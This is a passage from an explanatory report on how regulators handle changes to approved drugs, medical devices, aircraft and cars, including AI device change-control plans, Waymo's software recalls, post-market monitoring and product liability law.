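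Under section 314.70, a drug maker may also submit a protocol in advance that lists the studies it will run and the results it must obtain for a given type of change. If the FDA approves the protocol, the maker may later be able to report the change in a lower reporting category.

ICH Q12, an international guideline completed in 2019, builds on this approach with established conditions, the parts of an approved application that the maker may not change without telling the regulator. For a steam steriliser, the temperature and minimum time might be established conditions, while the brand of the machine might not. The maker handles everything else in its own quality system, which inspectors can examine later. A maker that understands its process well can justify fewer conditions or wider limits, which gives it a reason to keep studying it.

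### Devices: a new submission or a plan agreed beforehand

The maker of a device cleared through 510(k) must file a new submission for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, and for any major change to its intended use. If the maker decides that a change fits neither description, it writes a memo explaining why and keeps it on file. The FDA may not see that memo unless it inspects the company. When a maker files a submission, the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the time the maker takes to answer questions.

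Devices with premarket approval follow rules more like those for drugs. The maker files a supplement for a change that affects safety or effectiveness, and the FDA has 180 days to review a significant design change. Manufacturing changes usually need only a 30-day notice, and minor changes go into periodic reports.

These rules work best for products that seldom change. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, but expects AI-enabled devices to change throughout their use. In 2019, the FDA proposed letting makers include planned changes in the original submission, in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission. Congress wrote this approach into law in 2022 as section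 515C of the food and drug act.

The FDA issued its final guidance on plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts, according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The maker of a program that marks suspected tumours might write them as follows:

- The description of modifications would state that the maker will retrain the program on images from two more types of scanner.
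- The modification protocol would set out where the new images will come from, how the maker will test the new version, and what score it must reach.
- The impact assessment would weigh the benefits and risks, such as more false alarms on the older scanners, and explain how the maker will reduce those risks.

The agency recommends limiting the number of modifications in each plan (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*), and they must stay within the device's intended use. The tumour program could not become a fracture-finding program under its plan, nor could it keep learning by itself in hospitals without further checks.

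Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has already been updated this way. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the FDA authorised the program and its plan together, and how the developers later retrained the program. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of people without the disease it correctly clears). No patient could appear in both the training and the test data. The developers also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse for particular groups of patients.

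Few makers have such a plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4 per cent, had an authorised plan, as Eglovitch reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7 per cent. The two studies probably compiled their lists of devices differently. In April 2026, three of 27 newly authorised devices had a plan, according to *April 2026* (2026), a count by the consultancy Innolitics.

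Dabek and colleagues could not identify what discourages makers from using plans. One likely reason is that a plan helps only with changes the maker can foresee when first applying. Some makers may also conclude that a routine retraining would not significantly affect safety, so a memo is enough. Outsiders often can't tell what a plan permits, because for 28 per cent of the plans the public record lacked at least one of four recommended elements, such as the impact assessment.

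European law has no equivalent yet for medical devices in general. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that an update may count as a significant change and require a new conformity assessment, and that a pending reform would introduce plans like the American ones. The EU's AI Act already exempts changes from a new assessment if the maker defined them during the first one, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be.

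### Aircraft: minor, major and significant

The FAA classifies design changes as minor or major. Under section 21.93 of its rules, in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a change is minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. A maker can approve a minor change using a method the FAA has accepted, before sending the agency any data. For a major change, it must submit the data and show that the changed and affected areas meet the applicable standards.

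Those standards may have become stricter since the FAA first certified the aircraft. Section 21.101, the changed product rule, requires the maker by default to meet the standards in force when it applies for the change. The maker can use older standards if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, that it does not affect the area in question, or that meeting the newer standards would be impractical or add little safety. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* explains that the FAA limits the review to the change and its effects because it does not want to certify the whole aircraft again.

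Companies other than the original maker need a supplemental type certificate for a major change, such as installing satellite internet on an airliner or converting a passenger aircraft into a freighter.

An application for a change to an airliner stays valid for five years, which suggests how long a large change can take. The corrected MCAS software entered passenger service only after a 20-month grounding. The FAA was reviewing much else during that time, so the delay is a poor guide to ordinary updates, but even a small program can need a long review if it can move the controls.

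### Cars: an audited process, or no approval at all

Car companies began sending software to vehicles that customers already owned, sometimes to add driver-assistance functions that approval authorities had never examined. UN Regulation No. 156 (UN, 2021), in force since January 2021, covers these updates in Europe and other places that apply UN vehicle rules. The maker needs a certificate for its software update management system, which is the set of procedures it uses to prepare, check and record updates. An approval authority examines the system and can issue a certificate for up to three years.

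For each update, the maker must assess whether the new software changes an approved system, adds a function, or means the old test results no longer apply to the car. If the update affects an approval, the maker goes back to the authority, which can accept the existing evidence or ask for more tests. Otherwise the maker can send the update without asking the authority. It must still record the update's purpose, which systems it affects, whether the maker sought approval, and that the software passed verification and validation. If installation fails, the car must be able to restore the old version or enter a safe state.

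*Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page by the Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, calls this approach "audit based", unlike conventional vehicle rules. Since July 2026, the EU has also applied the regulation to new cars of older types if their makers send updates that affect approved characteristics. Regulators are still adapting the paperwork, and documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs include a 2026 proposal for approvals that distinguish software for new cars from software for cars already on the road. Germany also reported problems in a case where one authority had certified the update system and another had approved the vehicle.

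Under American self-certification, a manufacturer doesn't need federal approval for an over-the-air (wireless) update either, but it may not knowingly disable equipment that a federal safety standard requires.

Suppliers have less freedom than carmakers, which need no permission to replace the software that applies the brakes. Under AIAG's manual for the Production Part Approval Process, a supplier must notify its customer before it changes a material, moves its tools to another plant or introduces a new inspection technique. The customer then decides whether to demand a new approval file. A company that makes brake parts may therefore need permission to replace a camera in its factory.

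### Retraining the inspection classifier

The new glass and the retrained classifier are separate changes. If the glass has a different composition that could release impurities into the drug, the FDA may have to approve it before the maker sells any vials made from it, however good the classifier is. An aircraft maker that specifies a new panel material also changes the type design, even if only the panel's appearance affects the camera.

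The old set of 299 cracked vials is of little use for testing the retrained version, because they are made of the old glass. The engineers need cracked vials in the new glass, and until they have enough, it is safest to bring back human inspectors. They should also run the old and new versions on the same vials and compare the results vial by vial. If both versions catch 297 of 299 but miss different ones, the totals will match even though the new version can no longer detect some kind of crack.

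The permission the factory needs after those tests depends on the industry. The table assumes the classifier does the same job at least as well as before.

| Industry | Permission needed | Likely wait | Record left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Usually none before use | None | A validation report and, if the application covers the inspection method, an entry in the annual report |
| Medical devices | None for most 510(k) devices; a notice to the FDA for a device with premarket approval, if the change could affect safety | None, or 30 days | A validation file, plus any notice |
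| Aircraft | No prior approval, but the maker must notify the FAA if the change could affect inspection or conformity | None fixed | Quality records, plus any notice and repeated first article checks |
| Cars | The customer's approval if a supplier's contract calls for it; none in the carmaker's own plant | However long the customer takes | A new approval file, or only the carmaker's own records |

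The drug row changes if the retrained classifier may be worse. Cracks let microbes into a vial, and section 314.70 treats a change that may affect assurance of sterility as major. The maker would then need prior approval, which would likely take about four months for a brand-name drug. A maker that expects to retrain often could instead ask the FDA to approve a protocol, such as one requiring every new version to catch all of 299 fresh cracked vials. It would wait once, for approval of the protocol, and might then describe each retraining in its annual report.

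### Updating software already in use

The maker of the program that marks suspected tumours can update it under an authorised plan. If the new version passes the agreed tests, the maker installs it without waiting for the FDA, keeps the results in its quality records, and must tell users as the plan requires, for instance through revised instructions. Without a plan, retraining that could significantly affect safety requires a new 510(k), which in many cases takes at least three months, though the public then gets a summary of what the FDA cleared.

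An aircraft maker would first have to decide whether its update was minor. Retraining the Collins program that recommends cruising altitudes might count as minor, since pilots can ignore the advice. A new version of a network that moved the controls would be a major change, which the FAA would have to approve before airlines installed it. Each aircraft's maintenance record would show the installation.

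The rules for changed aircraft also let a maker leave unaffected areas alone, which is hard to do with learned software. When an engineer corrects one function in an ordinary program, the maker can trace which other functions depend on it and focus new tests on those. But retraining can alter nearly every weight in a neural network at once, leaving no part clearly unaffected, and most of the old test results then lose their value. Makers can reduce this problem by freezing some of the weights or by having ordinary software check the network's output.

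In Europe, a carmaker that changes the steering behaviour of an approved driver-assistance system would generally need the authority to extend the approval. How long that takes depends on whether the authority wants new tests. In the United States, the carmaker can release the update once it is satisfied with the change, and federal law does not require a public record. But if the update fixes a safety defect, recall rules apply, as they did when Waymo updated its driverless taxis to fix such defects.

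Drugs have no real equivalent. The closest is a new warning on the label, which can change how doctors prescribe tablets already on the shelf. Products that combine a drug with an AI-enabled device are a partial exception, because the FDA accepts change control plans for the device part if the device provides the product's main effect.

### Small changes that add up

Changes that each pass the rules can add up to a product very different from the one the regulator first approved. Suppose the tumour program finds 90 per cent of tumours, and its maker may release any version that is no more than two percentage points worse than the last. After five updates, the program could be finding only 80 per cent. Among 1,000 patients with tumours, it would miss 200 instead of 100. The Fibresolve plan prevents this by requiring each new version to meet the original targets, as well as comparing it with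 the previous version.

Aviation has the most explicit rule on cumulative changes. When the FAA decides whether a design change is significant, it must also consider all previous relevant design changes, and its guidance has a separate part on the cumulative effects of sequential changes (FAA, 2022). But the FAA can make exceptions, and it let Boeing leave a modern crew-alerting system out of the 737 MAX. Section 314.70 has no similar test for drugs, so a series of minor changes can go into successive annual reports without triggering a new review. The FDA advises makers of 510(k) devices to compare each new version with the last version the FDA cleared, which should catch gradual change if makers do it honestly.

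The best figures on accumulated changes come from heart implants. Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (*JAMA*, 2014) studied pacemakers, defibrillators and related devices that the FDA approved between 1979 and 2012. They found 77 original approvals and 5,829 supplements, which are approvals of later changes. The median device had 50 supplements, and 37 per cent of all supplements changed the design. Only 23 per cent of the 180-day supplements approved from 2010 to 2012 included new data from patients.

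Most of those changes were probably harmless, and many must have been improvements. But the FDA also approved the Sprint Fidelis, a thinner wire connecting a defibrillator to the heart, as a supplement to an older product's approval, without requiring a clinical trial. About 268,000 patients had received one by the time its maker, Medtronic, withdrew it in 2007 because too many were fracturing. A broken wire can cause needless shocks or fail to deliver a necessary one. A trial of ordinary size might have missed the problem, since most fractures appeared only after months or years.

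### Calling a change minor

A maker that classifies its own changes can save months by choosing the lower category. Boeing's plan to present MCAS as part of an existing function had a similar aim. *New Proposed Standards for Distinguishing Major/Minor Changes in Type Design* (2009), by MARPA, an American association of aircraft-parts makers, argued that section 21.93 did not require makers to classify their changes at all. The FAA tells holders of type certificates that they must determine the proper category for each change they propose.

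In 2010 the Japanese company Olympus began selling a redesigned duodenoscope, a flexible tube that doctors pass through the mouth to treat blocked bile ducts. Olympus concluded that the changes did not need a new 510(k) and did not file one. The FDA later disagreed and asked for a submission in 2014, but did not clear a modified version until January 2016. By then, hospitals had linked scopes of this general design, from three makers, to at least 25 outbreaks of resistant infections and at least 250 sick patients. These figures come from *Preventable Tragedies* (2016), a report by Democratic staff of the Senate health committee. An FDA review in 2010 might not have found the problem, since infections also occurred with other makers' scopes, but without a filing the agency had no chance to look for it.

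The drug rules make this kind of mistake easier to catch. The FDA receives a description of every moderate change before the product goes on sale and has 30 days to move it to a higher category. Makers also have less reason to label a moderate change as minor, because the moderate category adds a month's delay rather than a full review. With 510(k) devices, the maker chooses between a private memo and a submission that may take months, and the FDA does not see the memos for changes it never reviews.

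### When approval takes so long that makers keep the old version

Long waits can also make products worse by discouraging improvements. Most of the evidence comes from companies that would benefit from looser rules. Pink Sheet's *Industry Backs 314.70 Reg/Guidance Changes To Further FDA's Quality Initiative Goals* reported that drug makers wanted supplements only for high-risk changes. Waits are a particular problem for drugs sold around the world, because each country reviews the same change on its own schedule. One-Voice-of-Quality, a group of senior quality managers at large drug companies, estimates that clearing a single change everywhere takes three to five years. Meanwhile, a factory may have to make the same drug in two ways for different countries or keep using the old process for all of them.

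Makers of medical AI in Europe often avoid the cost of reassessment by selling a model that never changes, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. But a fixed model can slowly become less accurate as patients, scanners and medical practice change.

Angle-of-attack indicators can warn the pilot of a small aircraft that the wing is close to a stall. They had been available for years when the FAA acknowledged in 2014 that the effort and cost of getting approval had limited their use in private flying. It then let makers apply with a letter stating that the equipment met a published industry standard. The FAA could relax its requirements safely because the indicator only adds information. It is not connected to the controls, and the aircraft must still meet its original standards if the indicator fails.

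## Monitoring, recall and withdrawal after release

A regulator can accept weaker evidence before release if somebody will notice a product's faults quickly and can correct them. The harm from a hidden fault is roughly the number of units in use, times the weekly chance that each unit hurts somebody, times the number of weeks until a working remedy reaches users. Suppose a million cars share a fault that hurts one person a week. Four people get hurt if the maker fixes it in four weeks, and 260 if the fix takes five years. A test that would have caught the fault but delayed a useful product by a year may not be worthwhile in the first case, but probably is in the second.

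This reasoning fails if the first accident is a catastrophe, as with an airliner, or if nobody can undo the harm. When Medtronic stopped selling its Sprint Fidelis heart wire in 2007, doctors generally left working wires in patients because removing one can tear a vein or the heart. The reasoning also fails if nobody notices the fault or if the remedy does not work.

### Aircraft: directives, investigators and confessions

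When the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or restrict them. Airlines may fly only aircraft that comply, and they must keep records for each aircraft, so a directive reaches almost the whole fleet. An emergency directive can ground an aircraft type within days, as one did with the MD-11.

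However, an airworthiness directive may prescribe the wrong remedy. Nine days after the Lion Air crash in October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the 737 MAX's flight manual for pilots whose aircraft pushed its nose down because of a false sensor reading. In December, the agency estimated that MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down, could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if left uncorrected, according to the House committee's report. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. Its pilots cut power to the stabiliser, as the instructions said, but could not move it by hand at the speed they were flying.

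Because the NTSB is independent, it can criticise the FAA, as it did over the missing door-plug bolts, but it can only make recommendations. The FAA must respond to these but may decline to follow them.

Aviation also collects reports of accidents that almost happened. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake there six weeks earlier. United then warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976, is meant to spread such warnings. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns.

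People who report also get limited immunity. If they file within ten days, the FAA will not fine them or suspend their licence for an inadvertent violation, provided it involved no crime or accident and they have not broken the rules in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation. It matters that NASA runs the system, because few pilots would report their own mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licence.

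Someone still has to act on the information that monitoring produces. The NTSB counted 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024 when airliners and helicopters near Washington's National Airport came within a nautical mile of each other with less than 400 feet of vertical separation. The FAA could have spotted the pattern in existing records, but the helicopter route stayed open until the collision of January 2025.

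### Cars: a duty to confess defects

Under section 30118 of title 49, a carmaker that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must tell NHTSA and the owners. NHTSA's rules give the maker five working days to report the defect to the agency. The maker must remedy the defect free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall, but makers usually act first. A car can be defective even if it meets every federal standard, so these rules cover bad driving by software, which self-certification does not.

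Owners can ignore a recall notice and keep driving, and often a quarter or more of the recalled cars never get the repair. Detection can also be very slow. General Motors engineers knew by 2005 that an ignition switch in some small cars could slip out of position, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. The company did not recall the cars until 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. NHTSA staff had considered a formal investigation in 2007 and 2010, but the agency decided against it each time.

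Since 2021, a standing NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles or advanced driver assistance, so the agency no longer has to wait for patterns to appear in ordinary crash data. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA (2026), which opened an investigation, Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later. But the order covers only crashes, so it does not require companies to report a car that breaks a traffic law without hitting anything.

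### Drugs and devices: most harm goes unreported

Drug makers must send the FDA any report of a serious and unexpected side effect within 15 days. Device makers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either. Makers usually depend on doctors and patients to tell them about these events, and doctors have no general duty to report them. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Drug Safety*, reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94 per cent of side effects went unreported.

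Such a system can still detect a rare and distinctive illness. Hardly anyone otherwise stops making red blood cells, so doctors noticed when Eprex patients did. A drug that causes more heart attacks is much harder to detect, because a doctor whose patient has one seldom suspects the drug. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in America in 1999. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among its users than among people taking an older painkiller, but Merck attributed the difference to a protective effect of the older drug. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among people taking it as among those taking a placebo. Graham and colleagues (2005), in *The Lancet*, estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

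Learned software in medicine has the same difficulty. If the program in the update case misses a tumour, the scan looks clear. The cancer may be found a year later, and the doctor may think it was not visible on the earlier scan. The inspection case is easier to correct once somebody has noticed the fault, because every vial carries a batch number. If the retrained classifier misses cracks, the maker can recall every batch the classifier inspected. But the factory's records would show only good vials, so the first warning might come from a hospital.

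Because reports are such poor evidence, the FDA often approves a product on condition that the maker does further studies. Makers are slow to finish them. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) cite a sample in which makers had fulfilled 31 per cent of these promises after five years. Woloshin and colleagues (2017), in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, found that five or six years after the FDA requested studies in 2009 and 2010, makers had completed 54 per cent of them and had not started 20 per cent. Some long studies cannot finish in five years, but a company that is already selling its drug also has little to gain from a study that might end the sales.

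Carpenter and Ezell argue that a drug company still has good reason to behave well even after an approval, because it earns most from its newest products and will need the FDA to approve the next one. This makes monitoring stronger where products also need approval before release. The record on follow-up studies suggests that this motive often isn't strong enough.

Withdrawal can be slow even when the promised study has a clear result. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on condition that its maker run a trial to confirm the benefit. In 2019 the trial found no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the company contested it, so the approval lasted until 2023 and women kept taking a drug that probably did not help them.

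### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent, Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. It owns its cars, monitors how they drive and can update all of them wirelessly within days. Its driving software should therefore be one of the easiest kinds of learned software to release first and correct later.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped for school buses but drove on too early. The company explained why in its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature that kept cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed a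 car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car on.

The old feature had not caused this problem before the update, and Waymo had not changed it. Testing the new predictions alone might have shown only an improvement, because the danger came from combining them with the old feature.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, soon after the release had reached most of the fleet. Engineers traced the cause in October, and the company sent a corrected version to every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The whole process took eight weeks, far less time than General Motors took with its ignition switch. But the cars drove about 16 million miles in those weeks, based on the rate of about two million miles a week given in NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Police issued 12 citations, and nobody was hurt.

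NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after learning of the problem from media reports. Waymo had seen a case weeks earlier, but there had been no crash for it to report under the standing order.

The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road. The district wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended", as Government Technology reported, and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo agreed to a recall but declined to suspend service because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). When Waymo filed the recall in December, all 3,067 vehicles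 it covered already had the new software.

On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children. It sent a question to a remote assistant, a human adviser, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Waymo may well have corrected the original fault by then, since the car did stop and wait. This time the same dangerous behaviour resulted from a person's mistake, which a software update could not correct.

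In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it identified came after Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This does not prove that the fix failed, because the faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the period since then includes more than 30 school weeks. If incidents had dropped from three a week to one, most would still have come after the fix. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the rate, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Both points come from Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a small blog's reading of the filing and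 the news reports.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had a similar problem on freeways, with clearer evidence that its remedy fell short. In April 2026 six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles. It updated the software to recognise construction zones better and give them priority over other hazards, and began returning to freeways on 25 June. These details are in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

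*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Three happened on 9 November, when Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

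California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its driving there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). California could act this quickly because driverless cars need its permission to operate, whereas NHTSA had never approved the cars and so had no permission to withdraw. Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets too (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

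On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was for the closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still developing a fix, so it kept its cars off freeways in the meantime. The other was for junctions where police direct traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, something had then briefly blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished the update for this second problem on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

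Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane incidents. But by the zero-failure formula, 11 independent entries without a collision would be consistent with a collision risk of up to 24 per cent per entry. The absence of collisions is therefore little evidence of how much danger people working behind the cones face.

### Why a software recall is different

A recall of an ordinary car part replaces one known component with another, and the main difficulty is getting owners to bring in their cars. Waymo doesn't have that difficulty, but its fixes for learned software have to work in situations that differ from the ones that exposed the fault. Better handling of ramp signs did not keep cars from driving between cones, and a release meant to deal with both did not keep them out of closed lanes in the autumn. Waymo can send a new version to every car long before it can know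 how well that version works, because school buses and closed lanes make up a tiny part of all driving.

But the operator of such a fleet can withdraw one function and leave the rest in service. In April 2026 a Waymo car encountered a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. The company recalled its software and tightened its limits on driving in bad weather while it worked on a permanent remedy. NHTSA (2026) accepted these limits as an interim measure but required an amended report once the permanent remedy was ready. It is harder for an airline to remove one unsafe function from an airliner, and impossible for anyone to do so with a drug.

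Withdrawing automated cars can increase injuries if they are otherwise safer than human drivers. Waymo says that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers noted. If that is even roughly right, taking the whole fleet off the road because of the school buses could have led to more injuries than it prevented. In the January incident, five other vehicles passed the same bus. But Austin had asked for much less than a full withdrawal. Keeping the cars away from children for a few hours each school day would have had little downside, and would have given Waymo time to show that its fix worked.

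The UN driving rules make monitoring after release a condition of approval. NHTSA is now considering a firmer check before release. According to Claims Journal, the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July 2026 that it would seek public comment on "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars, with tests to measure them, and wanted to finish the rules within President Trump's current term. Morrison wants standards objective enough for a maker to know for certain whether a vehicle meets them. Makers would presumably still certify their own cars, but the certification would cover how the cars drive.

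A required school-bus test, repeated for every release, might have caught the August 2025 fault before it reached the road, but only if the test included the moment after the car stops, when the bus is still loading. Before that autumn, few people would have thought to include it. Tests based on past incidents are a good way to keep old faults from coming back, but the agency will still need reports from the road to learn about new ones. Its present order requires those reports only if the car hits something.

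## How liability law replaces or reinforces approval

A manufacturer that expects lawsuits to make it pay for the harm its product causes has a reason to make the product safe, even when no regulator checks it first. This may partly explain why American cars go on sale without approval, but it doesn't seem to be the full explanation, because makers of drugs and airliners can be sued too and still need approval.

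### When lawsuits are enough

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) lists four factors that determine whether lawsuits or rules set in advance control a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

Companies usually know their own products better than a regulator does. This favours lawsuits over prior approval, because a company that expects to pay damages can work out which precautions are worth their cost. Lawsuits are also cheap to administer if accidents are rare, because people sue only after someone is hurt, whereas a regulator has to review safe products along with dangerous ones. But the threat of a lawsuit works only if the company has enough money to pay damages and the victims can find out who hurt them.

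Suppose a maker of injectable drugs has $100 million in assets. There is a 2 per cent chance that its process has a fault that would cause $500 million of harm. A further validation study would cost $4 million and cut that chance to 0.5 per cent. The expected benefits are:

To everyone: (0.02 − 0.005) × $500 million = $7.5 million

To the maker: (0.02 − 0.005) × $100 million = $1.5 million

The study is worth far more than it costs, but the maker skips it because the maker can't lose more than its $100 million in assets. The study would pay for itself only if the maker had at least about $267 million.

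A richer maker might also skip the study. If victims have a 50% chance of proving what hurt them, the study would save a maker that could pay the full $500 million only $3.75 million in expected damages. Courts could correct this by doubling the damages, which is one economic argument for punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss). Doubling would not influence the poorer maker, which would already lose everything. Compulsory insurance might influence it if the insurer charged less for a safer process, but the insurer would then have to inspect factories much as a regulator does.

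A rule that requires the study would apply to both makers, and also to a third whose process is already so good that the study lowers the chance of a fault by only half a percentage point. That maker would spend $4 million to prevent $2.5 million of expected harm, and the regulator might not know that it differs from the other two. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators lack information and lawsuits miss some of the harm.

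Large companies can run out of money too. Takata, a Japanese airbag maker, went bankrupt in 2017 after its exploding inflators led to the largest car recall in American history, and carmakers had to bear much of the cost. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American nuclear operators' liability for accidents at the most insurance the industry can get. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that the cap does not limit the damage itself.

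### Devices: full approval as a shield

Americans hurt by a product usually sue under state law. They may claim negligence, which means the maker failed to take reasonable care, or strict liability, which applies to a defective product however careful its maker was. Federal law can bar such suits, which is called pre-emption. When Congress gave the FDA power over new medical devices in 1976, it barred states from setting safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The courts had to decide whether a jury's verdict against a device maker counts as such a requirement.

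In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court let Lora Lohr sue Medtronic over a pacemaker that failed in 1990, probably because of a defective wire, and left her needing emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the wire through the 510(k) route and told Medtronic that clearance was not an endorsement of the wire's safety. The agency had found only that the wire resembled older ones, so it had set no design requirement that a verdict could contradict. A 510(k) review took an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for a full premarket approval.

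In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Charles Riegel, who had sued after a Medtronic balloon catheter burst during a 1996 procedure to open his blocked artery. His doctor had inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The catheter had premarket approval, which requires the maker to build a device almost exactly as the FDA approved it, so a jury that found the design unsafe would in effect be demanding a different one. The decision bars claims about design, testing, manufacture and labelling insofar as they go beyond federal requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* Patients can still sue if the maker broke a federal rule and state law imposes a matching duty, but much of the evidence of a violation is in the maker's own files.

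Two settlements suggest how much premarket approval protects a manufacturer from lawsuits. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis heart wire had premarket approval. Federal courts dismissed most of the suits over its fractures, and Medtronic settled in 2010 for $268 million. The metal-on-metal hip implant with 95 predecessors had reached the market through 510(k). Its maker, a Johnson & Johnson company, agreed in 2013 to pay about $2.5 billion to roughly 8,000 patients who had needed a second operation. The injuries differed, so the comparison is rough, but Medtronic clearly had the stronger legal position.

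The Court's majority in Riegel worried that a jury sees the patient a device has hurt but not the patients it has saved, whereas the FDA has to weigh both. This is a good reason to respect the FDA's judgement at the time of approval, but a weaker reason to bar suits over dangers the maker discovers later. Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, pointed out that drug makers had faced both FDA approval and lawsuits for decades.

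Most devices have no such shield. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices through 510(k) and gave premarket approval to 32.

### Drugs: who can change the label

Congress never wrote a similar clause for prescription drugs, so courts ask whether a drug maker could have obeyed both the FDA and state law. The answer often depends on the change-control rules.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against Wyeth even though the FDA had approved the drug label at issue. A clinic had injected Diana Levine, a musician, with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan. The drug got into an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. A jury found the label's warning too weak. The Court let the verdict stand because a brand-name maker can strengthen a warning at once through an immediate-effect supplement. To avoid liability, Wyeth would have needed clear evidence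 that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning.

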